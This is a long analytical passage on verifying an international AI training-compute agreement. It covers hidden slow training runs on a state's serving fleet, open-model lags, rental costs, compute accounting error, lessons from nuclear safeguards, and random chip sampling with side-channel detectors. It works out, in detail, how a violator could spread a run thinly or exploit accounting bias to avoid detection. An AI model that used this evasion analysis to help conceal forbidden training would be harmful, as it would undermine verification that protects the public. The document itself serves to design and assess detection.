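If the agreement stops the supply of new chips and slows progress in methods to a factor of 1.3 a year, the longest sensible run is 1 ÷ ln 1.3 = 3.8 years. Even with a frozen recipe, the reference run would keep about three quarters of its value, and a run of three years, the delay that Seferis and Fist consider safe, would keep 46%. If methods improved by a factor of 3 a year instead, the three-year run would keep only 4% (own arithmetic). If methods improved by a factor of 1.3 a year but hardware also improved by a factor of 1.35 and the state could buy it, the longest sensible run would be about 1.8 years.

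It's uncertain whether an agreement would slow progress that much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), an earlier paper by Gundlach's group, gives one reason to expect a large effect. It argues that growth in computation, rather than time, may explain most of the measured progress in methods, because some improvements save more computation in bigger runs. In the experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times more efficient than the older LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16. Developers who only scaled up their Transformers would therefore seem to have found better methods every year. A limit on training would stop this part of the trend immediately.

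Ho points out a weakness in this evidence, which is that the paper extrapolates to 10^23 FLOP from experiments that stopped at 10^18. He also notes that models improved over the year before his February 2026 article without much growth in training computation, which suggests better data, and a limit on FLOP doesn't restrict data. To get anywhere near 1.3 times a year, an agreement would probably have to restrict research as well, as the MIRI draft does. Scher and Thiergart note that progress could instead become faster than it is now if AI systems do research themselves.

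The agreement also determines what the secret model has to compete with. If everyone else obeys, lawful developers train up to the threshold with the newest methods, and their models slowly catch up with the secret one. For a threshold X and a yearly factor r, they match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and first-day methods after

ln(10^26 ÷ X) ÷ ln r

years from the start of the secret run. The table gives the lead that remains when the reference run ends, assuming a frozen recipe (own arithmetic).

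| Training threshold | Methods improve 1.3 times a year | 3 times a year | 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 16 years | 3.1 years | 18 months |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7.7 years | 12 months | 11 weeks |
| 10^26 FLOP | none | none | none |

The last row is zero because a lawful run just below 10^26 FLOP is as good as the reference run from the first day. A bigger secret run doesn't help much. At 3 times a year, lawful developers would match a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP within 18 months, almost four years before the secret job finished. A state with the reference fleet would gain nothing by breaking a 10^26 threshold at 1% of its chips, and would do better to wait and then train openly. At 1.3 times a year, the secret run would take more than five years of hiding and finish only about ten months before lawful developers could match it.

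With a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, cheating gives a much larger advantage, because the secret model is a hundred times the lawful size. Only MIRI's catch-up rate of 60 times a year would change this, by letting lawful models of 10^24 FLOP match the secret model about three weeks after its training ended. That rate seems unlikely to last under an agreement in which nobody trains the large models that small ones learn from. The table is also based on the assumption that improvements in methods are equally useful at every size. If some improvements mainly help large runs, lawful developers would catch up more slowly than the table shows.

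This means that the stricter an agreement is, and the better it works, the longer its verifiers have to keep looking for slow runs. That isn't an argument for high thresholds, which remove the reward for cheating by letting everyone build the same model openly.

### What anyone can download by then

Some developers publish their models' parameters so that anyone can run them. The state could simply use one of these open models. Epoch AI estimates that the most capable open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

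Suppose that, on the first day, the state knows how to train a model as good as the best one at the time. If the frontier keeps moving at its present pace and open models stay four months behind it, they will overtake the unfinished secret model in the fourth month. When the run ends in the thirteenth month, they will be almost nine months ahead of the secret model. The state would have gained nothing and risked its place in the agreement for over a year.

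Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If a state had started a training run of that size on 7 August 2025, the day GPT-5 was released, using 1% of the reference fleet, it would have finished around 21 April 2026 (own arithmetic). On 20 April, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K2.6, an open model that scores 151.6 on the index, against 150.0 for GPT-5. The margins of error overlap widely, so the two models are about equal.

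Open models have kept improving since then. Moonshot AI released the parameters of Kimi K3 in late July, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, in the newsletter codepointer, reports that the model scored 57.1 on an independent index by the firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 59.9 for the best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

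The real lag is probably longer than four months. *How far behind are open models* finds that, across 17 benchmarks, open models trail by 4 to 6 months when the test questions are public and by 8 to 10 months when they are private. Some developers may train on public test questions or very similar tasks, which would inflate their scores. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the lag is 6 to 7 months for hacking skills, which a government might care about more than the average. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, points out that such comparisons use simple test setups without the coding tools that developers train their models to use.

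Even a lag of ten months is shorter than the reference run, so open models would finish about three months ahead. To beat them, the state would have to plan from the start for a model well beyond the current frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the computation behind the largest models at about 5-fold a year. If methods also improve 3-fold a year, the frontier's effective computation grows 15-fold a year. To draw level with open models after thirteen months, the state's run would need about 7 times the effective computation of the best model at the start if the lag is four months, or about 2 times if the lag is ten months (own arithmetic).

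The number of FLOP used in training doesn't reliably predict who would win. The open model Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on the index than Grok 4, which xAI had released six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but even if it's ten times too high, Kimi K2.5 needed far less computation.

Open models advance this quickly because their developers are free to train large models and can learn from rivals who train even larger ones. Most of that would stop under an agreement that every major developer obeyed. The secret run would still have to beat the open models published before the agreement to be worth anything, but open models would no longer improve at the present rate. A slow run therefore makes little sense now but would make considerably more sense under such an agreement.

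### The price in money

Ten thousand chips running for 389 days use about 93 million chip-hours. The operator already has the chips, so the best measure of their cost is what someone else would pay to use them. Estimates of that price vary a lot.

Renting an H100 cost just under $2 an hour in January and close to $3 by August, according to the price tracker Silicon Data, cited in the Russian news article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a market average of $2.82. Renting on demand, without a long contract, costs more. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The totals below are my own calculations.

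| Price per H100-hour | Basis | Cost of the reference run |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | Roughly the level of January 2026 | $187 million |
| $2.82 | SemiAnalysis average | $263 million |
| $4.50 | Nebius, on demand | $420 million |

About $260 million is the most sensible figure to use, but it could change considerably during the run. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reported in May that the H100 rental price had risen 63% in a month, according to the data company Ornn. By the autumn, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cited Ornn for a rise of only 35% since January. Either the price had fallen back, or the spring rise began from a low point.

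Old chips are not a cheap alternative at present, since rents for the six-year-old A100 have also risen this year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the higher prices to a surge in demand for chips, driven by coding assistants, open models and newly funded laboratories. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens is growing by about 10 times a year, while the capacity to serve them is growing by only 3 to 4 times. In such a market, most chips that a state diverts during busy hours would otherwise have done paid work.

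The rent already includes electricity, which is a small expense by comparison. Assuming each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the whole run uses about 131 gigawatt-hours. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about $10 million (own arithmetic). If the job runs only on chips that would otherwise stand idle at night, electricity is close to the full cost.

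Lost sales could cost much more than the rent. DeepSeek claimed a theoretical profit of 545% on its costs, which means revenue of about 6.5 times what its servers cost. At that ratio, a chip that costs $2 an hour would bring in about $13 an hour, and the operator would give up $1.2 billion over the run by diverting chips to training (own arithmetic). That is an upper limit, because it assumes every diverted chip would otherwise have been serving paying users full-time. Rents and profits would probably also fall if an agreement moved many training chips into serving.

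A fast run would be somewhat cheaper. On a dedicated cluster with 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP would take about 70 million H100-hours and cost $198 million at the same rent. To finish in 90 days, the developer would need about 32,500 chips. Nvidia's newer B200 has about 2.3 times the H100's rated speed and rented for $5.50 to $5.80 an hour in August. With B200s, the same 90-day run would take 14,300 chips and cost $170 to $179 million. At Nebius' October price of $8.50 an hour, it would cost $262 million, so whether newer chips save money depends on where the developer rents them (own arithmetic).

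The slow run thus costs perhaps a third more than a fast one on the same chips, entirely because of its lower utilisation. At 20% utilisation, it would cost about $395 million, twice as much as the fast run. Any large state could afford either sum. Renting the whole reference fleet for a year would cost about $25 billion at $2.82 per chip-hour, and a state with that much to spend could bear the loss of 1% of the fleet.

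Much of this money is wasted because the training methods become outdated during the slow run. If methods become 3 times as efficient each year and the run keeps its original recipe, a rival using the methods available when it ends could train an equal model for about $80 million, at the same rent and utilisation (own arithmetic). The state would have paid more than three times that.

Sevilla and colleagues point out that their limit doesn't apply to developers who rent a small part of the available chips. Those developers have a strong incentive to wait as long as possible and then train briefly on a very large number of chips. A state with a serving fleet is in much the same position. A four-day run on the whole fleet would use no more chip-time than a slow one and lose almost nothing to obsolescence, but the state's users would lose service for those four days.

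## What accounting for the fleet's total use can and cannot detect

If a state stopped serving its users for four days to train a model, the outage would reveal the training. A job on 1% of the fleet leaves the service running, so a verifier has to find it some other way. The cheapest checks rely on a job's size, so they are poorly suited to a slow run that uses little of the fleet at once.

### Satellites, inventories and power meters

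Satellite images show buildings, cooling equipment, power lines and, in infrared, waste heat. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) says that such methods, which need no cooperation, help a state learn the broad outline of a rival's investment in chips and power but are of limited use for learning what the chips compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement to other checks, mainly for finding undeclared sites. The slow run uses no undeclared site, so the images look the same with or without it.

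A chip inventory can't reveal the slow run either, but it is still necessary because it makes it harder for the state to move chips to a hidden site. It also gives the verifier a figure for the fleet's capacity, which outsiders can't estimate well on their own. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the median error of past intelligence estimates of hidden military assets, such as tanks and warheads, at 15%. According to the essay, chips are likely to be easier to count than missiles, but foreign agencies probably couldn't tell whether China had moved 5% of its computing capacity to secret data centres.

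Power meters respond to what chips are doing. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the reference fleet draws up to 1.4 gigawatts, and the ten thousand diverted chips account for 14 megawatts of that, or 1% (own arithmetic). The visible change is smaller, since those chips would have drawn some power anyway. Ordinary demand changes the load much more: on the day DeepSeek described, its average number of busy servers was 18% below the peak. Detecting a steady 1% in such a fleet's electricity bill would require knowing quite precisely how much power the lawful work should have used.

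### Comparing capacity with declared work

In compute accounting, the operator declares all the work its chips did, the verifier checks the declarations, and the two compare the total with what the fleet could have done. If the declared work accounts for nearly all of the capacity, too little remains for a forbidden run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version in which trusted hardware issues a receipt for each workload and the receipts add up to the data centre's capacity. The hardware would also have to confirm that idle chips were idle, which matters a great deal in a serving fleet with a lot of slack.

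The verifier needs both totals in the same unit. One of the methods that Baker and colleagues set out uses chip-hours:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (rated operations per hour × utilisation)

The verifier can count the chip-hours and, with some effort, check the declared operations and the rated speed. Utilisation is harder to check. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and how engineers set up the job.

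Suppose a busy fleet serves its users at 10% of rated speed, but the verifier assumes 11%. The declared operations then account for only 91% of the chip-hours, and 9% appear to be missing even if the operator is honest. If the verifier instead assumes 10% when the true figure is 11%, the declared work can appear to fill the whole fleet while leaving 9% of it free. With an error of one percentage point in utilisation, the verifier therefore misses, or wrongly suspects, nine times as much chip-time as the reference job uses (own arithmetic).

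A second method estimates operations from power draw. This requires knowing how many operations a chip performs per unit of energy, which changes with the type of work, clock speed and temperature. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that the speed of its Llama 3 training run varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

Repeated operations are another source of error. Scher and Thiergart point out that a training run declared at 10^25 FLOP may have taken 1.5 × 10^25 if the chips recomputed intermediate results to save memory. Inference doesn't normally repeat operations this way, so this error mostly affects fleets that also do some lawful training.

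Nobody has published the total error of such an account for a large serving fleet, so the calculations below assume that each account has a standard error of 5% of the fleet's capacity. Most of the conclusions depend more on whether the errors are random than on that number.

### What repeated accounts can detect

Let f be the diverted fraction and s the standard error of one account, both as shares of the fleet's capacity. In each period, the unexplained share averages zero if the operator is honest and f if it is running the job. After n periods, the unexplained shares of a cheating operator add up to about n × f. Independent random errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only as s × √n. The signal, in standard deviations, is therefore

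signal = (n × f) ÷ (s × √n) = f × √n ÷ s

In the reference case, f is 1% and s is 5%. With daily accounts, n is 389 and the signal is 0.01 × √389 ÷ 0.05 = 3.9 standard deviations. A fleet with no hidden training would reach that level in only about one in 25,000 tests. With monthly accounts, n is just under 13 and the signal is 0.7 standard deviations, which a fleet with no hidden training would exceed almost a quarter of the time (own arithmetic).

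The advantage of daily accounts depends on how many independent errors the run spans, not on how often the accounts are drawn up. The comparison assumes that a monthly account is off by 5%, just as a daily one is, which happens when the same error lasts all month. If each day's error were independent, a monthly total would be off by only about 0.9%, and the monthly test would work as well as the daily one. A verifier who repeats the same mistake in thirty daily accounts does no better than with one monthly account.

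A given model needs a fixed number of fleet-days, W, so a run of n days diverts f = W ÷ n. Putting this into the formula for daily accounts gives

signal = W ÷ (s × √n)

The signal is inversely proportional to the square root of the run's length, so spreading the work more thinly helps the cheater here, even though it gives the verifier more days of data. But to halve the signal from 3.9 to 2.0, the state would have to run the reference job on 0.25% of the fleet for 4.3 years (own arithmetic). That wait would make sense only if the agreement had also slowed research.

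### Why a constant error doesn't average out

A bias is an error that keeps the same sign and roughly the same size in every account. The utilisation error above is a bias, because a verifier that assumes 10% today due to a flaw in its model of the chips will assume 10% tomorrow. As days are added up, the total error from the bias grows exactly as fast as the total diversion, so more accounts don't help the verifier tell them apart.

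If the verifier knows only that its accounts may be off by a constant amount with a standard deviation of b, the signal becomes

signal = f ÷ √(s² ÷ n + b²)

As n grows, the first term under the root shrinks toward zero, but the signal can never exceed f ÷ b. With b = 1%, the signal in the reference case drops from 3.9 to just under 1. The table gives the chance of an alarm by the end of a 10^26 FLOP run, with daily accounts and an alarm threshold that a fleet with no hidden training would cross 5% of the time (own arithmetic).

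| Diverted fraction | Length of the run | Chance of an alarm, random error of 5% | The same, with a 1% bias as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78 days | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 389 days | 99% | 25% |
| 0.36% | 3 years | 76% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 10.7 years | 35% | 6% |

In the last column, the slowest run has barely more chance of causing an alarm than an honest operator does.

With a larger bias, the state would not need to train slowly. If 5% of the fleet's capacity stays unexplained every day and the verifier has to accept that as normal, the state can use all of it, which is fifty thousand chips, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in about 78 days. The verifier could refuse to accept the discrepancy, but then it would accuse honest operators too. Baker and colleagues expect this problem if the verifier makes cautious assumptions about utilisation, since an operator with less efficient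 software would fail to account for its chips. They suggest helping such operators reach the assumed efficiency, possibly with compensation.

Calibration is the more direct remedy. A verifier could measure the unexplained share during an initial period and then look only for changes, which would remove any constant bias. This reduces sensitivity somewhat because the baseline has errors of its own. With a 100-day baseline, the signal in the reference case falls from 3.9 to 1.8, and even a baseline as long as the run gives only 2.8 (own arithmetic). A job already running during the initial period would also become part of the baseline, unless inspectors calibrated on chips whose work they control. Baker and colleagues propose small trusted clusters of the same hardware, though these carry some risk if the manufacturer has tampered with the chips. Calibration also goes out of date. In a fleet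 that grows 2.6-fold in a year, more than 60% of the capacity is new by the end, even if the operator retires nothing, and the served models have probably changed as well.

The verifier may detect more by keeping a separate account for each part of the fleet. Suppose it divides the reference fleet into 100 sections of ten thousand chips. If the whole job sits in one section, all of that section's lawful work is missing, a shortfall of 20 standard deviations on the first day if the daily error is 5%. The state could divide the job among sections, but each of the 39 copies of the reference model needs about 256 chips close together, so the job can be spread over at most 39 sections. With one copy in each, those sections would be missing 2.6% of their capacity and the other 61 none. If errors are independent from day to day, the shortfall in each affected section would reach about ten standard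 deviations after 389 days, and comparing the sections would cancel any bias common to all of them (own arithmetic).

This is the most promising form of accounting for detecting a slow run, but it works only if biases are similar across sections and the operator can't invent declared work for the diverted chips. The first condition is hard to meet when some sections hold older chips or serve different models, and the verifier can check the second only by sampling individual workloads. The method also needs more equipment. A few standard meters can measure a whole data centre, but Baker and colleagues estimate that small error bars might require a sensor or network tap for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. One per rack would be much cheaper but less precise.

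### What nuclear inspectors learned about slow losses

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has dealt with a similar problem since 1969, when it first inspected a reprocessing plant, a factory that dissolves used reactor fuel to recover the plutonium. Plutonium moves through such a plant as a liquid or powder, so inspectors can't simply count items. They draw up a balance instead:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + inputs − outputs − closing stock

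Measurement errors alone make the result differ from zero, so the inspectors estimate its standard error and test whether the shortfall is too large to be due to chance. They also compare the shortfall with a significant quantity, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly what a state would need for a first bomb.

In nuclear safeguards, abrupt diversion means removing a significant quantity at once, and protracted diversion means removing a little in each of many periods. The slow run is a protracted diversion of chip-time.

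Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the IAEA's former formula for the smallest loss that a balance can be expected to reveal:

detectable loss = 3.29 × relative standard error × throughput

The factor 3.29 is the sum of two margins of 1.645 standard deviations, one to limit false alarms to 5% and the other to raise the chance of detection to 95%. In 1990, Marvin Miller of MIT applied the formula to Japan's large Rokkasho plant, which was still being planned. Assuming a 1% error and one inventory a year, he calculated a detectable loss of 246 kilograms, or more than thirty significant quantities. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, also worried that uncertain measurements at large plants might conceal the diversion of significant quantities.

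Shorter periods between inventories make abrupt diversion easier to detect. Miller found that weekly inventories would reveal the sudden loss of one significant quantity at a large plant. Dividing 246 kilograms by 52 gives 4.7, which is below the 8 kilograms in a significant quantity. But if the weekly errors are independent, a thief who takes the same small amount every week could remove about 34 kilograms in a year before reaching the same odds of detection. If the error is a constant bias, the thief could remove 246 kilograms (own arithmetic, ignoring errors in measuring the stock). A full inventory takes about a week, so plants can't do one every week. They use near-real-time accountancy instead, in which operators estimate the material inside running equipment and close a balance much more often.

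With frequent balances, inspectors can use a sequential test, which looks at the accumulated evidence after every balance. One common form keeps a running score:

new score = previous score + latest unexplained share − allowance, or zero if that is negative

An alarm sounds when the score passes a set limit. For the reference fleet, the test would use daily accounts with a random error of 5%, an allowance of 0.5% and a limit of about one fleet-day. An honest operator would then get one false alarm every ten years on average. The test would catch the reference job after about 170 days on average, with about 44% of the training done (own arithmetic, by a standard approximation). A constant 1% error in an honest fleet's accounts would set off the alarm just as quickly.

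This sort of bias caused serious trouble at a plutonium fuel factory in Tokai, Japan. Powder stuck to the inside of the equipment, and by 1994 the material unaccounted for had reached about 69 kilograms. The operator had built a system to measure the powder in place, but Lyman reports that its overall uncertainty was about 15%, partly because of bias. That is more than 10 kilograms, which is larger than a significant quantity (own arithmetic). Even if all the missing plutonium was in the equipment, the IAEA couldn't use those measurements to rule out, with 95% confidence, that someone had taken enough for a bomb. The operator eventually spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and brought the amount unaccounted for below 10 kilograms.

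The nearby reprocessing plant had a different bias. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) reports that the gap between the plutonium that reactors were supposed to have shipped and the amount the plant received varied systematically with the type of reactor. It also describes the lack of reliable figures for the operator's measurement errors as a major problem for near-real-time accountancy there. Without such figures, an inspector can calculate a shortfall but cannot reliably tell whether measurement error explains it.

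A leak at the British plant Thorp shows how a slow loss can escape notice even when nobody is hiding it. About 190 kilograms of plutonium leaked from a broken pipe next to one of the tanks used for accounting, and nobody noticed for roughly eight months. Four years earlier, the operator had said that its near-real-time accountancy was fully operational. Accounting did help reveal the leak, since the first warning came from the plant's safeguards staff, because several of the safety instruments were faulty.

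The IAEA still calls accountancy a measure of fundamental importance, but complements it with monitoring and with containment and surveillance, such as seals and cameras.

### Where the comparison fails

Missing chip-time is harder to check than missing plutonium. The Tokai operator could open the equipment, recover the powder and weigh it, but a verifier who finds 1% of last March's chip-time unaccounted for can only go back to the records, if someone kept trustworthy ones. The finished model would be proof, but a computer file is much easier to hide than 8 kilograms of plutonium.

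Lawful waste is also far larger in a serving fleet, since a reprocessing plant should lose almost no plutonium.

In other respects the AI verifier has an easier task, at least under a high threshold. One significant quantity is about 0.1% of the plutonium that passes through Rokkasho in a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 3.9 fleet-days, or about 1.1% of the reference fleet's annual capacity, which is about ten times larger as a share. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 0.011%, about a tenth of the share that nuclear inspectors have struggled to find (own arithmetic). A secret model would also probably lose its value far sooner than stolen plutonium.

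The nuclear record comes mostly from cooperative states, but a state hiding a forbidden training run would cooperate only as far as it had to. Lyman quotes members of the team that developed safeguards for Rokkasho, who said the most important factor was open and full cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator.

### How accurate the accounts would have to be

An agreement could set the accuracy of its accounts by how long it wants to delay a violator. Three years, the delay that Seferis and Fist consider safe, is a reasonable test. The diverted fraction must then stay below

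largest unexplained share = fleet-days needed ÷ 1,096 days

For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the share is 3.9 ÷ 1,096, or 0.36%. The table applies the same rule to other runs on the reference fleet at 30% utilisation. Its last column divides each share by 3.29 to give the total error, including bias, at which the verifier would have a 95% chance of detecting that share and a 5% chance of a false alarm (own arithmetic).

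| Size of run | Largest unexplained share | In H100-equivalents | Total standard error needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.0036% | 36 | 0.0011% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.036% | 360 | 0.011% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0.36% | 3,600 | 0.11% |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.8% | 18,000 | 0.54% |

A training run of a given size and length needs the same number of chips in any fleet, but these are a smaller share of a larger fleet, so its accounts must be more accurate to give the same protection. To make a 10^26 FLOP run take more than three years, the accounts for Google's five million H100-equivalents could leave no more than 0.07% of use unexplained. For the smallest estimate of China's serving fleet, the limit would be 0.8%.

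If the errors were random, the verifier could reach the accuracy needed for the 10^26 FLOP row, because a standard error of 3.6% a day averages down to 0.11% over three years of daily accounts. For 10^24 FLOP, each day's standard error would have to be 0.036% (own arithmetic). Bias does not average out, so it must stay within the figures in the last column however long the verifier keeps counting.

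The only numerical target in the proposals considered here is much looser. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calls for a method that accounts for more than 95% of computation. The verifier would recompute a sample of the declared requests, measure how much chip-time or memory they take, and compare the total with the servers' capacity. The essay describes this as probably practical within a year, though with many snags, and reports no known prototype that has reached the target. A later note in the essay is more optimistic, particularly about the version that counts memory. Counting memory wouldn't change the result much for the slow run, because the training state of all 39 copies of the reference model would fill less than 1% of the fleet's memory (own arithmetic).

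For a 10^26 FLOP run to take three years, the 5% gap would have to be 14 times smaller. For a 10^24 FLOP run, which the state could finish in 19 hours using the whole gap, it would have to be 1,400 times smaller. The essay chose 95% because it assumes that a state might already have about 5% of its chips in secret data centres, so hiding less than that in the declared fleet would add little. The target is more useful against much larger runs. A state that used the whole 5% for three years could perform about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP on the reference fleet, so such accounts would leave no room for a larger run in that time (own arithmetic).

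Baker and colleagues don't promise high accuracy either. They think devices outside the chips suit situations where "significant error bars are acceptable" and a small undeclared share isn't a major concern. They consider only uses of thousands of chips for several months. The reference job falls within that scope, but a three-year run of 10^24 FLOP on 36 chips is far outside it. Scher and Thiergart rate accounting as moderately feasible within a year but don't specify a maximum error.

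Chips that logged their own work could give the smallest margins of error, according to Baker and colleagues, and the receipts proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* would serve a similar purpose. Counting work directly avoids having to estimate utilisation from outside. But Baker and colleagues warn that a determined state could probably get around both on-chip and off-chip methods until researchers make substantial progress, and insecure chips might need replacing. Accounting by outside measurement cannot be the main safeguard for a ban at 10^24 FLOP. It could work at 10^26 FLOP if inspectors kept separate accounts for small sections of the fleet and kept the remaining bias to about 0.1%, which nobody has yet shown to be possible.

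## What random checks of chips and workloads would find

Small errors in an account of the whole fleet's computing can hide a forbidden run. A verifier can instead pick a chip and a moment at random and find out what that chip was doing. One proven case of undeclared training is enough to show a violation, however much lawful work the fleet also does.

### Why a thinner run is no harder to hit

Suppose the verifier makes n such checks a day. The job takes up a share f of the fleet's chip-time, so each check has a chance f of landing on it. Let r be the chance that a check which lands on the job recognises it as training. Over a run of T days,

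expected hits = n × T × f × r

T × f is the number of fleet-days the run needs, W, so

expected hits = n × W × r

The chance of catching the job over its full run doesn't depend on the fraction of the fleet diverted. If the state cuts that fraction from 1% to 0.1%, each check is ten times less likely to land on the job, but the job takes ten times as long, which gives the verifier ten times as many days to check. With accounting, by contrast, a thinner diversion is harder to detect because it produces a weaker signal.

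When hits are rare and independent, the chance of at least one is approximately

detection = 1 − e^(−n × W × r)

The reference run needs 3.9 fleet-days, so one perfect check a day (r = 1) gives 3.9 expected hits and a 98% chance of detection. A 95% chance requires 3.0 expected hits. The table shows how many checks are needed on the reference fleet at 30% utilisation (own arithmetic).

| Size of run | Fleet-days | Checks a day for 95% detection, perfect recognition | The same, 1% recognition |
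|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.039 | 77 | 7,700 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.39 | 8 | 770 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3.9 | 0.8 | 77 |

These are few checks for a fleet of a million chips. Finding even the smallest run would take 77 checks a day, which would cover fewer than one chip in ten thousand. Accounting would need a total error of about 0.001% to find the same run.

If the state accepts slow links or frequent interruptions to stay inconspicuous, utilisation falls and its job occupies more chip-time, which gives the verifier more chances to find it. At 10% utilisation, the reference run needs 11.7 fleet-days, and one perfect check every four days gives a 95% chance of detection (own arithmetic). This assumes that a check can recognise a training chip even while it is waiting for data.

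A larger fleet needs proportionally more checks. Finding a 10^26 FLOP run among Google's five million H100-equivalents would take about four perfect checks a day. If the reference fleet grows 2.6-fold a year and the job keeps its 1% share, the run takes 268 days, and one check a day has a 93% chance of finding it, compared with 98% if the fleet doesn't grow (own arithmetic). An agreement should therefore set the number of checks per chip.

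### Shavit's logged snapshots

The argument goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes that chips keep a record of their own activity. At random moments, about once every ten days, a chip's built-in software would briefly pause the chip's work and copy the model parameters in its memory. The operator would store the copy, and the chip would keep only a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the copy but doesn't reveal its contents.

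Inspectors would later pick chips at random, examine them for tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the operator would have to supply a training transcript containing the training data in order, the settings, and versions of the model saved along the way. The inspectors would repeat a few short stretches of the training and check that each ends close to the next saved version. They could use an authentic transcript to work out how much computation went into the model.

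Shavit calculates that inspectors would need 60 samples a year from 100,000 H100s, or about 6,000 from ten million, to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. That implies about 600 a year for the reference fleet. The formula above gives only about 170, mainly because Shavit cautiously assumes that training uses a chip's full rated speed and so takes less chip-time (own arithmetic).

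Shavit also estimates how many inspectors it would take to catch a 10^25 FLOP run anywhere in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. They would have to examine about 232,000 samples a year. If each inspector examined a thousand, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

A snapshot proves a violation only if the chip took it after the run had passed the legal limit. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers runs of at least twice the limit, though the verifier can lower the target to catch smaller runs. The table above assumes a stricter rule, under which any undeclared training in the serving fleet is a violation.

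Shavit's proposal is a design with several open problems. Someone with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's security, so inspectors must look for damage. Researchers have also produced false transcripts that passed the original method for checking them. Newer work addresses parts of this problem. *ReplayAudit* (2026) replays sealed records of fine-tuning. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it rejected false error reports, skipped updates and a swapped batch of data, though the paper says such tests "do not prove the protocol". *Training Witnesses* (2026) assumes a trainer who tries to forge the record, and reduces what a verifier must trust to a series of hashing steps that take little compute. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) says governments have to rely on developers' own reports because no technical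 means of verifying training exists.

### What the sampling argument assumes

The operator must not be able to predict the sample. It must also commit to its records before the verifier draws the sample, or it could write an innocent record for whichever chip the verifier chose. It can do this by giving the verifier hashes of the records as the work happens.

Every chip has to be eligible for a check. Shavit would exempt some chips used for education, small research projects and scientific computing, at least until inspectors can reliably tell such work from training. But the reference job needs only 1% of the fleet, so if that much were exempt, the whole job could run on exempt chips and checks would never find it. For a three-year delay, exemptions would have to stay within the same limits as unexplained chip-time in the accounts, which for a 10^26 FLOP run means 0.36% of the reference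 fleet.

The last column of the table also assumes that failures of recognition are independent, so that each check that lands on the job has a fresh 1% chance of success. If there is instead a 1% chance that the method works against this operator at all, thousands of checks still give only a 1% chance of detection. This is a good reason to use several unrelated kinds of check, even if some are weaker than the best one.

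Finally, the argument assumes that a thin job is as easy to recognise as a concentrated one. Shavit found that training for up to a hundred times longer on fewer chips reduces detection by less than 5%, but this calculation assumes that every sampled chip holds a usable snapshot. Whether other checks work equally well on a thin job depends on what they measure.

### Whether a thin job is harder to recognise

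Some signs of training clearly weaken when a job is spread thinly. Scher and Thiergart rate recognising training by the number of chips it uses as unlikely to work between states, because a state is in effect a single customer that can split a large job into small ones. A power meter for a whole site has a similar weakness, because a small job barely changes the reading. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) concludes that such a meter can detect synchronous training and that hiding the training from it is expensive, but its evidence comes from a simulated data centre.

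Measurements on individual chips should remain more effective when training is spread more thinly. A copy of the reference model needs the same-sized block of chips however slowly the state trains it, so cutting the diverted fraction from 1% to 0.1% mostly reduces the number of copies from 39 to four. Each chip used for training does much the same work in both cases.

The best published results for single chips come from *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026). A sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 measured the current ten million times a second. The 930 five-second recordings covered seventeen language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. A detector using these recordings told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. The researchers then tried four ways of making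 training look like inference. A detector hardened against such methods, but not prepared with the one being tested, caught at least 99% of the training for three of the four and did worse on the fourth.

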